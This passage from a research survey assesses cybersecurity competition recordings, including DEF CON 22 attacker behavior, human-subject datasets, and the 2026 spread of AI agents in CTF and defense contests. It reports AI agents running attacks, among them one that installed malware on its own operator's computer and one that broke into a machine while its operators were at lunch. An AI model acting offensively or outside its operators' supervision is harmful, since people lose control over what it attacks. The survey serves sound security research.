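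Competitions are also too short for some detectors. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like, then flags anything different. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* provided two weeks of traffic without attacks for this training. The 2009 exercise lasted four days, with attacks every day. A four-day recording also can't show how normal weekday traffic differs from weekend traffic.

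The preparation day in an exercise like Cyber Czech doesn't provide normal traffic either, because the defenders are changing passwords, closing accounts and installing updates. A detector trained on that day might treat a busy administrator as normal and an ordinary user as suspicious.

Sangster and colleagues propose longer competitions, possibly lasting months and running over the real internet. This would fix several problems, but they acknowledge that it would need much more work on safety and privacy. It would be easier to record the competition network for a few weeks before the event, while people use it normally. Organizers would have to build the network earlier but wouldn't need the red team for longer.

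### Adding ordinary traffic

Researchers can also combine attacks from one recording with ordinary traffic from another, which they call "overlaying" or "salting." Ring and colleagues say a dataset without normal users is still usable if merged with other traffic. Several well-known datasets were made this way. ISOT, for example, combines hostile traffic from the Honeynet Project, which runs decoy computers, with ordinary traffic from an Ericsson laboratory and a US national laboratory.

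Merging lets researchers measure false alarms on more realistic traffic. They don't need it just to correct for the share of hostile traffic, because they can use the formula above with any value of p.

Carelessly merging recordings from different networks can recreate the problem with the DARPA data. If every attack comes from a competition and every harmless packet from a university, a detector can learn to tell the two networks apart by their addresses, time-to-live values or timing, and score very well without learning anything about attacks.

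Cordero and colleagues built a tool, ID2T, to avoid this. It measures the properties of a recording of ordinary traffic, including its addresses, time-to-live values and packet rates. It then generates attacks with similar properties, inserts them at the chosen times and writes a file of labels. It also tests the original traffic for suspicious patterns, and researchers could run these tests on a competition recording before training anything on it.

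ID2T works well for scans and most break-in attempts, but it can only approximate attacks that change how the rest of the network behaves, such as floods. Any attacks already in the original recording will also be unlabeled, so a detector that finds them will seem to be raising false alarms.

The attacks that ID2T inserts are also synthetic, so using it gives up the main advantage of a competition, that people carried out the attacks. Researchers could instead take real attacks from a competition and rewrite their addresses and other fields to match the ordinary traffic. This is difficult because an attack includes replies from the victim, a competition server that doesn't exist on the other network. The method is probably most useful for attacks on common software that both networks have.

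### Grouping alerts into attacks

Competition recordings may be better suited to alert correlation, which means grouping the alerts that belong to the same attack. A break-in might cause 200 alerts for an initial scan, then ten for failed logins and one for a strange outgoing connection. An analyst would much rather see these as one incident. Testing correlation requires many multi-step attacks, and a shortage of ordinary traffic matters less.

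Nazir and Khan (2019), in *Combinatorial Optimization based Feature Selection Method*, say that the early DEF CON data, from 2000 and 2002, have been useful only for this purpose, because the traffic is mostly hostile. That is fair for any test that involves false alarms, but too strict in general. A researcher who identifies attacks by some other means, such as searching for stolen flags, can use the recording to measure what share of them a detector catches, even without ordinary traffic.

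The 2023 Locked Shields data are probably the better choice for alert correlation. They include both Suricata's alerts and the identifiers that link flows to documented attacks, so a researcher could have a program group the alerts and then check whether each group matches a single attack. The 2024 release, *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)*, also has a file of attack descriptions, which researchers could use to test whether a grouping method still works a year later.

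The main difficulty would be alerts that don't match any listed attack. Some would be false alarms, but others would come from real attacks missing from the 2023 list, which covers only the red team's significant actions. A researcher could estimate how many there are of each by checking a random sample by hand. The hard cases would require the original packets, however, and the public 2023 release contains only flows.

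## Do competition attackers behave like real intruders?

Competition attackers probably resemble real intruders in how they find and exploit flaws, but much less in what they do after breaking in. They have little reason to hide, and the rules often determine what they attack and when. Fifteen of the 20 teams at DEF CON 22 sent more than 95% of their stolen flags across the network in plain text or in Base64, which anyone can decode.

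The best argument for studying these attackers is that they are skilled people who work out their own moves under time pressure while others try to stop them. A team could reach the 2014 DEF CON final only by winning the previous final, winning another qualifying contest or finishing near the top of DEF CON's own qualifier.

Some players also attacked machines that the organizers had not set up as targets. Yam found four computers, belonging to HITCON, More Smoked Leet Chicken and Gallopsled, that had scanned other players' computers and made roughly 3,800 to 4,900 connections each. HITCON found a database management page on one of Gallopsled's machines, guessed several addresses and tried to inject a database command, apparently without success. A scripted attack would not do this unless its author had planned for it.

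The contest is also realistic in that players attack flaws that have no patch. In its report on break-ins it investigated during 2025, the security firm Mandiant estimates that attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

However, only 32% of those intrusions began with an exploit. In 11%, the intruders deceived people by telephone, and in 10% they used access left by an earlier break-in. An attack-defense competition has no help desk to call, so its recordings cover only one of the ways intruders get in.

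### Stealth at DEF CON 22

Yam measured stealth by the share of each team's redeemed flags that he could find in the traffic. He also counted how often each team's exploits succeeded. The table gives the top five teams and three others. An active round is one in which the team redeemed at least one flag. Runs per flag is the number of successful exploits divided by the number of flags found.

| Team | Rank | Successful exploits per active round | Runs per flag | Flags found in traffic |
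|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 1 | 310 | 27 | 99.2% |
| HITCON | 2 | 65 | 17 | 51.1% |
| Dragon Sector | 3 | 60 | 13 | 99.6% |
| Reckless Abandon | 4 | 91 | 20 | 57.2% |
| blue-lotus | 5 | 232 | 43 | 99.6% |
| BalalaikaCr3w | 17 | 541 | 151 | 99.1% |
| Gallopsled | 18 | 30 | 7 | 63.9% |
| HackingForChiMac | 20 | 403 | 108 | 99.8% |

PPP averaged about 310 successful exploits a round, although 76 would have been enough to steal every flag from 19 rivals running four services each. It needed even fewer than 76, because it couldn't break into every service in every round. PPP redeemed fewer than 12 flags per active round, so it stole each one about 27 times on average. Yam may have counted some runs twice by searching both the attacker's and the victim's captures, but even half of 27 would be far more than PPP needed.

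The shares in the last column are probably a little too low because the recorder missed some packets. Hiding flags seems to have made little difference to the results. The five teams with the lowest shares finished 2nd, 4th, 11th, 13th and 18th.

Even when PPP encoded flags, it may not have been trying to hide anything. All 173 encoded flags came from the e-mail service, and PPP sent more than 2,200 others in plain text, so the encoding was probably a by-product of how its exploit for that service worked.

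Teams were careless in smaller ways too. Half sometimes made the victim's server open a new connection to deliver the flag, and several chose memorable port numbers for that connection, such as 1337, which hackers read as "elite." A defender who noticed this could have blocked those ports.

This surprised Yam, who had expected teams to attack sparingly so that rivals wouldn't notice and copy their exploits. He suggests that the teams cared more about points than about protecting their exploits, or that they didn't know when each round began and attacked constantly to avoid missing one.

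Stealth was also nearly pointless in the contest, because the live display showed every successful attack and victims had little reason to switch a service off. The lack of stealth at DEF CON is therefore good evidence of how skilled people respond to these rules, but not of how they would behave if being discovered meant losing their access.

The 2021 final could provide a better test, because attackers there could keep an attack out of the victim's captures by accepting half the points for it. If the archived traffic includes those attacks, a researcher could count how often teams made this choice and check whether they did so mainly to protect new exploits.

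### Scripts on timers

Much of the traffic that looks like human activity comes from scripts. Yam plotted the traffic that HITCON, PPP and blue-lotus sent to rivals' services in rounds 91 and 92 and found spikes at regular intervals. Blue-lotus attacked more often than the other two. He saw no change in the pattern when round 92 began, so the scripts were probably running on their own timers.

Suppose Heron's script attacks Otter's shop, waits 20 seconds and repeats. A researcher who measures the time between attacks will find gaps of about 20 seconds all afternoon, whether Heron's players are watching the results, working on another service or eating lunch. The gaps are set by the delay that someone typed into the script. If the researcher treated them as a measure of human speed, they would wrongly conclude that Heron's players were very fast and never tired.

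Some events in the traffic do reflect a person's decision, such as the first use of an exploit or a switch to a new version. PPP used roughly three versions of its exploit for the game eliza over three days, so a very large number of attacks may reflect only a few decisions. A researcher could look for these decisions by grouping similar attacks, setting aside those that repeat at nearly equal intervals, and keeping the first of each group. This would show when a player started using each version, but not how long the version took to write. As with first-score times, some of the new versions would be copies of a rival's.

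Automation alone doesn't make competition attackers unrealistic. According to Kutscher, criminals who break into a network often hand over access to a second group, and the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial break-in. Researchers would also learn very little about how fast a person works from the packet timing of such an intrusion.

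### A red team with a timetable

In defense competitions, the larger problem is how much the attackers choose for themselves. The red team in the 2019 Cyber Czech exercise knew the network well and had planted weaknesses in its machines, so the recording is poor evidence of how intruders explore an unfamiliar network or find a way in.

The red team also had a timetable with 16 entries, which covered the whole six-hour contest.

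| Time from start | Planned attacks |
|---|---|
| 0:00–1:00 | Reconnaissance, then denial of service |
| 1:00–2:00 | Web attacks and phishing |
| 2:00–3:00 | Web attacks, ransomware and denial of service |
| 3:00–4:00 | Data theft and sabotage of a critical application |
| 4:00–4:30 | None |
| 4:30–6:00 | Sabotage, with another denial of service |

The organizers rated the attacks in the first hour as low in importance and most of those in the last hour as very high. This order makes sense for a class, since the learners face minor problems before serious ones. But it would be strange for an intruder who wanted the data, because flooding the public servers in the first hour warns the defenders two hours before the planned theft.

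The timetable also reduces the number of independent observations. The red team played the same scenario against all five blue teams at once, so if phishing messages reach all five networks at about 1:30, they reflect a single decision by the planners.

The red team could depart from the plan, however, and Tovarňák and colleagues say the organizers encouraged it to be creative. Any departures are probably the most useful part of the recording for studying attackers. A researcher could look for them by comparing the timetable with the flows.

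### Hours instead of weeks

Real intruders usually stay much longer than a competition lasts. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, the period before anyone detects an intruder, was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. Play at DEF CON 22 lasted less than 23 hours in total.

The median stay was even longer, at 122 days, both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Some intruders who used a back door called BRICKSTORM went undetected for almost 400 days. Mandiant (2026) links the overall rise in length of stay to a subset of intruders who remain hidden for longer, often in network-edge equipment that lacks the usual monitoring.

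These figures exaggerate the difference in one way, because dwell time includes time when the intruder is inactive. An intruder may do nothing for a week, so a 14-day intrusion could involve fewer hours of activity than a DEF CON weekend. The figures may also understate the difference, because they leave out intrusions that nobody has detected yet. These missing cases are censored observations, like the teams that never scored on a service.

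Some intruder behavior takes longer than a competition allows. A spy can wait for an administrator to log in, copy files slowly enough to avoid attention, or leave and return months later. At DEF CON, a flag was worthless after five minutes, so attackers had no reason to wait.

Kutscher describes a growing split between intruders who are criminals and try to do damage immediately, and those who are spies and try to keep their access. Competition attackers work at a pace closer to the criminals'. But ransomware groups now put much of their effort into destroying backups so that victims can't recover, and attack-defense competitions give no points for that.

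Competition recordings have an advantage over evidence from real intrusions because they usually include the start of the attack. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so an investigator who discovers a year-old intrusion may never find out how it started.

### Recordings of the attackers themselves

Ordinary competitions were not designed to measure people. *Battle Ground* (Savin, Asseri and colleagues, 2023) cites other researchers who make this point and prefer controlled experiments. Savin's team recorded a short game in which they could log what each player typed. *A Cybersecurity Dataset Derived from the National Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (2019) covers a student contest in which everyone attacks.

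Two larger recordings come from ReSCIND, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that looks for ways to use attackers' mental biases against them. IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* (2025) describes the program's own contest. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments by one of the program's research teams.

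| Recording | People | Task | Live opponents | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSCIND Phase 1 | 26 | Four challenges in small networks | None described | Packets, machine logs, keystrokes, screen video, questionnaires |
| GAMBiT | 59 or 61 | 16 hours in a simulated company network | None described | Packets, keystrokes, commands, notes, questionnaires |
| Battle Ground | 10, of whom 8 played | One-hour attack-defense game | Yes | Keystrokes, commands, screen video |
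| Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition | Student teams | Test of a company's network | None | Packets and logs |

Records from the attacker's own computer show the work that players do before they attack, which is the largest gap in the DEF CON data. Questionnaires can add what the player was trying to do. But most of the attackers recorded this way faced no defender, so the recordings can't show how they would react to one.

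#### ReSCIND Phase 1

The ReSCIND contest took place in four sessions in March and April 2025. Each participant received a cover story and a login to a computer with standard attack tools, and then had to find a flag in a small network. The designers had planned a route to the flag but didn't reveal it. Participants had no internet access inside the environment, so they couldn't install their own tools. This restriction makes their work easier to compare, but it excludes the custom software that DEF CON teams depend on.

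The organizers designed two of the challenges to reveal loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A third tested base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. The fourth, intended as a baseline, contained decoys.

The data come to 1.3 terabytes. The keystroke files have no timestamps, which is a serious weakness in a recording of human behavior. However, each participant's keystroke file and screen video start when they connect, so a researcher could use the video to estimate when they typed a command. The terminal histories have timestamps to the second.

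The evidence supported few of the main hypotheses, and the groups were too small to test some of the others. Participants showed little loss aversion overall in the challenge that framed the choice as a loss. IARPA found a strong link between loss aversion and part of a standard questionnaire on decision-making. It had expected this link, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but 26 participants is a small sample for a study of individual differences.

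#### GAMBiT

Participants in GAMBiT had much more time. Between July 2024 and March 2025, each spent two eight-hour days attacking a private copy of a company network with about 40 machines, where software imitated ordinary users. They could choose their own methods, but the organizers updated the objectives every four hours and put some parts of the network off limits.

A keylogger recorded what participants typed on their starting computer, along with text they copied. Participants also kept notes and reported every hour which techniques they had planned and which they had used. These hourly reports are the most useful addition because they let researchers compare what participants planned with what they did. However, they also interrupted the attack, and real intruders don't face such interruptions.

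The three releases total about 5.6 terabytes. Only the first includes its packet captures as a download, and researchers have to request the others. The keylogger covered only the starting computer, so it didn't directly record activity on the machines that participants broke into.

Beltz, Chen and colleagues report the results in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025). In the first and third experiments, they planted "triggers" meant to bring out biases. One was a set of accounts with names ending in "-adm" that seemed to have administrator rights but did not. Another was a notes file containing a password that offered a quick but risky way forward. The second experiment had no triggers and served as the control.

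The researchers ranked progress through the network from 1 to 12, and most participants never got past rank 2. They had all passed a skills test, and those with higher scores got further. This is a reason for caution in judging intruders from incident reports, which cover people who broke in and leave out those who gave up.

Participants in the control group aimed 67.8% of their commands at machines on the route to the most valuable targets, compared with 49.5% in the third experiment. The researchers assigned each command to the machine the participant had last named, a crude method but the same for both groups. The triggers also seem to have made attackers easier to detect, since one of the early machines produced more alerts when the triggers were present.

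These results are decent evidence that decoys waste attackers' time, but weaker evidence that biases are the reason. Trying a password found in a file takes seconds and is often sensible, yet Beltz and colleagues count immediate use as the biased choice. The fake administrator accounts did not significantly change how often people used administrator accounts or how soon they first tried to gain higher privileges. The evidence that triggers slowed progress is also borderline, with a p-value of 0.0495.

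The number of participants is uncertain too. The two papers agree on 19 people in the first experiment and 20 in the second, but one gives 20 for the third and the other gives 22. The statistical tests comparing the last two groups seem to cover 39 people, judging by their degrees of freedom, and the results paper doesn't explain why anyone was left out. Counting the participant folders would be a good first step for anyone reusing the data.

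Other researchers have begun to use the data. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) draws on four psychological scales that participants completed before they started, including one for willingness to take risks and two for resistance to being swayed by how a choice is worded.

#### The penetration testing competition

In the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition, student teams examine a company's network as hired consultants would. The dataset is a better source than DEF CON on how people explore a network, because the students aren't also defending their own services. Savin and colleagues describe a 2022 study of the contest that sought to learn how people look for vulnerabilities. It arranged players' actions into timelines and labelled them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

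However, no team defends the network and the students have permission to be there, so the recording can't show how they would hide or what they would do after losing access. It is a better record of how consultants work than of how criminals or spies do.

#### Battle Ground

Battle Ground is the only one of the four with both live opponents and a record of what players typed. Ten volunteers from one American university's hacking team took part. Eight played an attack-defense game in two teams of four, and the other two did separate exercises. The researchers logged 2,994 commands in an hour.

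Their main measure was keystroke accuracy:

A = K / C,

where K is the length of the command that the player finally entered and C is the number of keys pressed to produce it. A player who presses 26 keys to enter a 23-character command has an accuracy of 23/26, or 88%. Savin and colleagues suggest that a drop below a player's usual accuracy could be a sign of tiredness or frustration, but they had no earlier measurements to show what was usual for each person.

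More experienced players reportedly tended to be more accurate. This trend depends partly on a single advanced player, whose accuracy is 70.8% in one table and 76.3% in another. The lower figure is below the intermediate players' average of about 73%. The winning team also differs between the text and the tables, so the data are safer to use than the published comparisons.

Savin and colleagues also built a tool for labelling each command with an ATT&CK technique, but they had not finished the labelling when they published. They did not label defensive actions or ask players what they were trying to do. Their software also couldn't reconstruct commands that players recalled with the up arrow, which is a common way to repeat an attack. A second attempt could fix most of these problems, but an hour of play by eight students is too little to show how attackers in general respond to a defender.

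## Are recent competition recordings still recordings of humans?

Researchers can no longer assume that recent recordings show only people at work. By 2026, leading teams at some competitions were using AI agents for much of their work. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. The usual recordings don't show which actions the agents took. Recordings from before 2023 are the safest evidence of how people work without AI, but the software and tools in them are getting old.

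### Six years of picoCTF logs

The largest body of evidence comes from picoCTF, a yearly contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students. In *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026), Kearns, Jones and colleagues analyze its logs from 2021 to 2026, when 14,286 people took part in 2,978 teams. Players solve separate puzzles, for example by finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, and submit the flag hidden in each one. The logs show how quickly players solved the same kind of task each year, but not how attackers deal with an opponent, because nobody defends the puzzles.

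For each hard challenge, the researchers measured the time from the start of the contest to the first correct answer by any team. The median was between 40 and 340 minutes in each of the five earlier years, but only 5 minutes in 2026. The average solve rate for hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%.

The table shows the results near the top of the rankings. The contest lasted 14 days until 2024 and 10 days after that.

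| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The 19-point rise from the 2025 figure to 100% is less remarkable given that the figure rose by 21 points between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The five-minute median is much further outside the earlier range.

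The first-solve time for a challenge is the fastest team's time, so a few teams with good agents could have produced the whole drop in the median even if most teams were slow. The clock also starts when the contest opens, not when a team begins the challenge. If three people spend two hours on easier challenges before starting a hard one, those two hours count toward the hard one's solve time, whereas a team with enough agents can start every challenge in the first minute. Part of the drop therefore probably comes from working on many challenges at once.

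### Was AI the cause?

The logs record submissions but not the tools used to make them, so Kearns and colleagues infer that AI was the main cause by arguing against three other explanations.

The organizers first argue, based on their own judgment, that the challenges did not get easier. They add that similar flaws used to take days to solve, which fits poorly with their median solve times of 40 to 340 minutes. Giving new challenges of the same design to supervised students without AI would test the argument directly. If the students also solved them in minutes, the challenges themselves would explain the short solve times.

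The second explanation is that someone leaked the answers. Leaks in earlier years produced late clusters of solves among weaker teams, while the change in 2026 appeared as soon as the contest opened, which is good evidence against leaks during play. A leak before the opening could produce fast early solves, but it would have had to reach a great many teams without anyone noticing.

The weakest argument is the one against a stronger field of players as the explanation. Kearns and colleagues reason that more talent would have raised everyone's results, yet returning players improved less than before. Among those who returned in 2022, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But a percentile depends on the other players, so an influx of strong newcomers would push returning players down. The 2022 contest also had a larger beginners' track, which may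 have brought in weaker players for returning players to overtake. The results from American schools are more convincing. The share of middle and high school teams that solved any hard challenge rose from about one in five in 2025 to half in 2026, and schoolchildren are unlikely to have become that much more skilled in a year.

There is also direct evidence that some players used agents. Some accounts submitted wrong flags faster than a person could. Several players told the organizers that their agents had found fake flags on websites and submitted them without checking them. Kearns and colleagues treat this part of their study as preliminary, and it covers only a fraction of the players.

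Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a contestant's account of another puzzle contest, at the BSidesSF conference in San Francisco, supports the same conclusion. It reports that almost half the players there had ChatGPT open in 2025, when it could solve only the easier challenges. In 2026 the top ten teams automated the entire process, and 16 teams solved everything. The writer, who finished fifth playing alone in 2025, estimates finishing about 75th in 2026 without AI. Given several independent pieces of evidence, AI is very likely the main cause of the change at picoCTF, although the logs can't show how much of the change it caused.

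### Agents on both sides of the 2026 collegiate final

AI has also changed contests with live opponents. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition of April 2026. Ten student teams and one team made up entirely of AI agents each defended a network against professional attackers.

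Several attackers directed their own agents. Dan Borges used his to install malware on several dozen machines while he planned the next stage. One agent also installed it on Borges's own computer, apparently to learn what it did. David Cowen and Evan Anderson, who were attacking the AI team, sometimes left their agents running while they went out for food. During one lunch, an agent noticed that the defenders had installed a new program, looked up its default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents.

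If a researcher used a recording of this event to measure how quickly attackers notice a new weakness, the time between the installation and the break-in would look like evidence of an alert human attacker, even though Cowen was out buying food.

The student teams' data are affected too. Borges was attacking students, as was a red team member who blogs as Qweary and describes running two groups of agents at once in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026). The account is first-hand confirmation that attackers relied on these tools, even if one doubts its claims about their effect. A student team that recovered slowly may have done so partly because it faced more simultaneous attacks than the same number of attackers could have managed in 2017.

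It is harder to tell how much AI the students used. NCCDC allows only internet resources that are free and available to every team, which seems to exclude paid chatbots but not free ones. Regional events can vary the rules. Qweary's *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave each student team at the Western regional in March $100 of access to its Claude models. Researchers will need each event's local rules even to guess how much AI its students used.

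The AI team used up to 32 agents, against eight students on each of the other teams, and finished seventh of 11. That ranking combines running services, completing business tasks and resisting attacks, so it doesn't show how well the agents defended. It also applies only to the models of April 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing models. That test doesn't show where the newer models would place against students, but the April result probably underestimates them.

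The NATO center that runs the military exercise Locked Shields introduced AI agents into Crossed Swords, its exercise for attackers, in November 2026, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). If the center releases recordings of its recent exercises, they may not be comparable with the 2023 and 2024 data.

### How common are agents among the best teams?

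Some of the few available counts come from Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests. Its 2026 contest for corporate security teams had separate accounts for AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 such accounts across 54 teams, though only 46 of the accounts were active. Seventeen of the top 25 teams (68%) had one, compared with 16 of the next 75 (21%).

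Yet agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags and earned 4.6% of the points across the whole contest, in which most teams had no agent account. The agents' share within the 17 leading teams would be more useful, but Hack The Box doesn't give it. The 4.2% is also best read as a minimum, because a flag that a player got from a chatbot and submitted personally would count as human-submitted.

For the same reason, the figures don't establish that weaker teams avoided AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) concludes that those who could have used help mostly didn't bring an agent. That may be true of designated agents, but a beginner can use a chatbot in a browser without an agent account. Hack The Box also warns that the link between agent use and rank doesn't prove that agents improved results.

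Hack The Box's timing data suggest an earlier change than picoCTF's. The median time of correct answers, measured from the start of the event, fell from 1,564 minutes in 2024 to 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. About 80% of the drop had happened by 2025, when picoCTF's median first-solve time hardly changed. But the number and mix of challenges changed each year, and Hack The Box says it can't isolate a cause.

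Researchers can't correct for AI by multiplying every team's results by the same factor. In a separate contest in November 2025, Hack The Box found that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The gap in speed, by contrast, was wider among the best teams. A correction based on the whole field would therefore be wrong for the top teams, which researchers most want to study.

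### Recording who did what

A recording now needs to include which actions involved AI, because researchers can't tell from packets alone. If a Heron player asks an agent for an exploit against Otter's shop and then runs it, the traffic may be identical to that of an exploit she wrote herself. Speed isn't a reliable sign of AI either, since teams at DEF CON 22 in 2014 were already attacking with scripts on timers.

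A yes-or-no label would also be too crude. Heron's agent might write an exploit, and a player might choose the targets and set a timer to launch it 200 times. Organizers would do better to record who chose the target, who wrote the code and who decided to run it. They would need to do this only once for each new exploit or change of plan, not for every connection.

Organizers have tried several ways of collecting this information. At CSAW, a student-run security event, an AI hacking contest required teams to submit their conversations with models or complete logs of their agents' actions. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) divides the entries into those guided by a person, those produced by an agent alone and those that combined the two. A team got no points for a challenge if its log contained the correct flag but not the steps that led to it. This rule gives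 players a strong reason to keep good records, but checking the records takes work, and a defense competition produces far more actions to check than a set of puzzles does.

Organizers can also provide the AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues gave 41 players in a 24-hour university contest an assistant that saved every exchange, and collected 2,299 messages. Teams handed over larger parts of the work as the contest went on. A single label for each team would not have shown this change. Nor would a questionnaire before the contest, because many players had said they intended to cooperate with the assistant rather than delegate to it.

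This approach works only if players use the monitored service. At the Western regional, the organizers routed both sides' sponsored accounts through a logging system. But Qweary had trouble with the logging system on the first day, received keys that bypassed it, and also used a personal account throughout. The log therefore contains only some of the AI use, so researchers can't label everything else as human.

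The easiest improvement would be to give every agent its own network address, similar to Hack The Box's separate accounts. The packet capture would then show which connections came from agents, without extra work for the players. It would still miss code that an agent wrote and a person ran, so organizers would also need a short log of those cases.

### Choosing a cut-off date

Without such records, the date of an event is the best rough guide to how much AI the players used.

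| Period | Likely use of AI | Examples of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Little or none from chatbots | DEF CON 2014, 2018 and 2021; collegiate finals 2011–2017; Cyber Czech 2019 |
| 2023–2024 | Chatbots that explain code and write scripts | Locked Shields 2023 and 2024; part of GAMBiT |
| 2025 | Chatbots common, some agents | Rest of GAMBiT; ReSCIND Phase 1 |
| 2026 | Agents common among leading teams in some contests | Logs from picoCTF and Hack The Box |

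Studies of human speed or skill should use data from before 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even an early chatbot could help a player write a script faster without leaving any sign in the competition's traffic. This cutoff excludes the Locked Shields recordings, but those are mainly useful for testing detectors, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a person typed the commands.

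A cut-off at the end of 2024 is reasonable for studies of what attackers choose to do, such as which machines they try first. Until then, a person probably still had to pick the targets and run the commands in most cases. The picoCTF data show no clear break before 2026, but they would look much the same if many players had used AI for small tasks.

A later cutoff for assuming that recordings show only humans would be hard to defend. Anthropic entered Claude in a collegiate qualifier in February 2025. According to Include Security, players at the DEF CON final that August solved two challenges with major help from AI. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* describes that final as an early warning of what followed.

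The conditions of an event can matter more than its date. In 2025, ReSCIND's participants had no internet access inside the test environment, and the organizers recorded their screens. Participants could have consulted a chatbot on another device, so the data may include some AI-assisted work. Even so, the data are better evidence of human work than data from a 2024 contest in which players had open internet access and nobody recorded their screens.

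The disadvantage of an early cut-off is that people's tools have since improved, even without AI. Some DEF CON teams lacked a decompiler in 2014, but since 2019 anyone has been able to download Ghidra, a free decompiler from the NSA. A team's first-score time from 2014 is therefore probably longer than the same team's would have been in 2022.

A recording's age matters even more for detectors, since Leoste's detector did far worse on data from just one year later. Age matters less for questions about behavior that don't depend on particular software, such as whether teams copy their rivals' attacks. The DEF CON 2021 final is probably the best compromise for studying human attackers. It came before ChatGPT but after good free decompilers, and its recordings are public. No defense competition is as good a choice, because the national collegiate recordings end in 2017 and Cyber Czech has only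 flows and logs.

Competitions can still produce new human data. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all generative AI, including automatic code completion. UMassCTF (2026) offered the same challenges in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one for people who prefer to play the traditional way. Comparing the two could help estimate how much AI adds, but players chose their own division, so differences in skill would affect the result. The organizers also rejected monitoring software as too invasive, so there is no simple way to check compliance.

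Teams may be more honest about their AI use when prizes are small. KalmarCTF had a separate scoreboard, with no prizes, for teams that declared they used little AI. Sylvie (2026), an organizer of another contest, points out that these teams had no real incentive to lie. For research, a contest held in one room on the organizers' computers would be more reliable, because the organizers could block outside AI services and record the screens, but it would have fewer players than picoCTF.

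## What recordings exist of AI agents attacking defended systems?

Several research groups have recorded automated attacks on defended systems, but outsiders can download very few of the logs. The best open dataset, *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026), records attacks by a conventional program rather than a language model. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) and *Synthetic APTs* (2026), both by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, report experiments in which language models both attacked and defended, but the published material is mostly tables of results. The largest collection of agent logs, described in Mayoral-Vilches's *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), is available only to its maker's partners and customers.

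| Recording | Attacker | Defender | Records kept | Public part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-defense matches, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Agents' logs, scores, tokens, costs | Results of each match, log excerpts |
| Crate, April–May 2026 | Lore, an automation program | Trained programs, a simple rule, or nothing | Security events, both sides' actions | Full download (547 MB) |
| *Synthetic APTs*, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini | Both sides' logs | Results of each run, some timelines |
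| CAI corpus, March 2025–May 2026 | People using many models | Not recorded | Prompts, model replies, commands, outputs | Statistics only |

### Fifteen-minute matches in 2025

The 2025 experiment is the closest to a human attack-defense competition. Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, which gave the two teams in each match identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to defend its machine and another to attack the rival's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4 in CAI, an open-source harness from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. A team could earn 300 points for stealing two flags and 200 for keeping its services up.

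The paper dates from October 2025, but the matches probably took place between May 14 of that year, the date of the model version, and June 25, when Hack The Box closed the platform. Several generations of models have come out since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3–42.5% |
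| Stole the first flag | 6 | 13.0% | 6.1–25.7% |
| Stole the second flag, which required full control | 1 | 2.2% | 0.4–11.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2–67.8% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept services fully up | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9–37.9% |
| Did both and kept the rival out | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6–28.2% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the defenders' advantage disappears once services have to stay up, but the data are too few to show that the two sides were equal. The interval for the difference between the rates of break-ins and of repairs that kept full uptime runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. Attacking and defending also weren't equally hard, because the defending agents started with full control of their machines and the attacking agents had only an address.

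Repairing a flaw did not visibly protect teams. According to the match table, rivals broke into 8 of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw and 5 of the 21 that didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. Some repairs may have come too late or fixed the wrong flaw, and a machine with an obvious flaw is easier both to repair and to attack.

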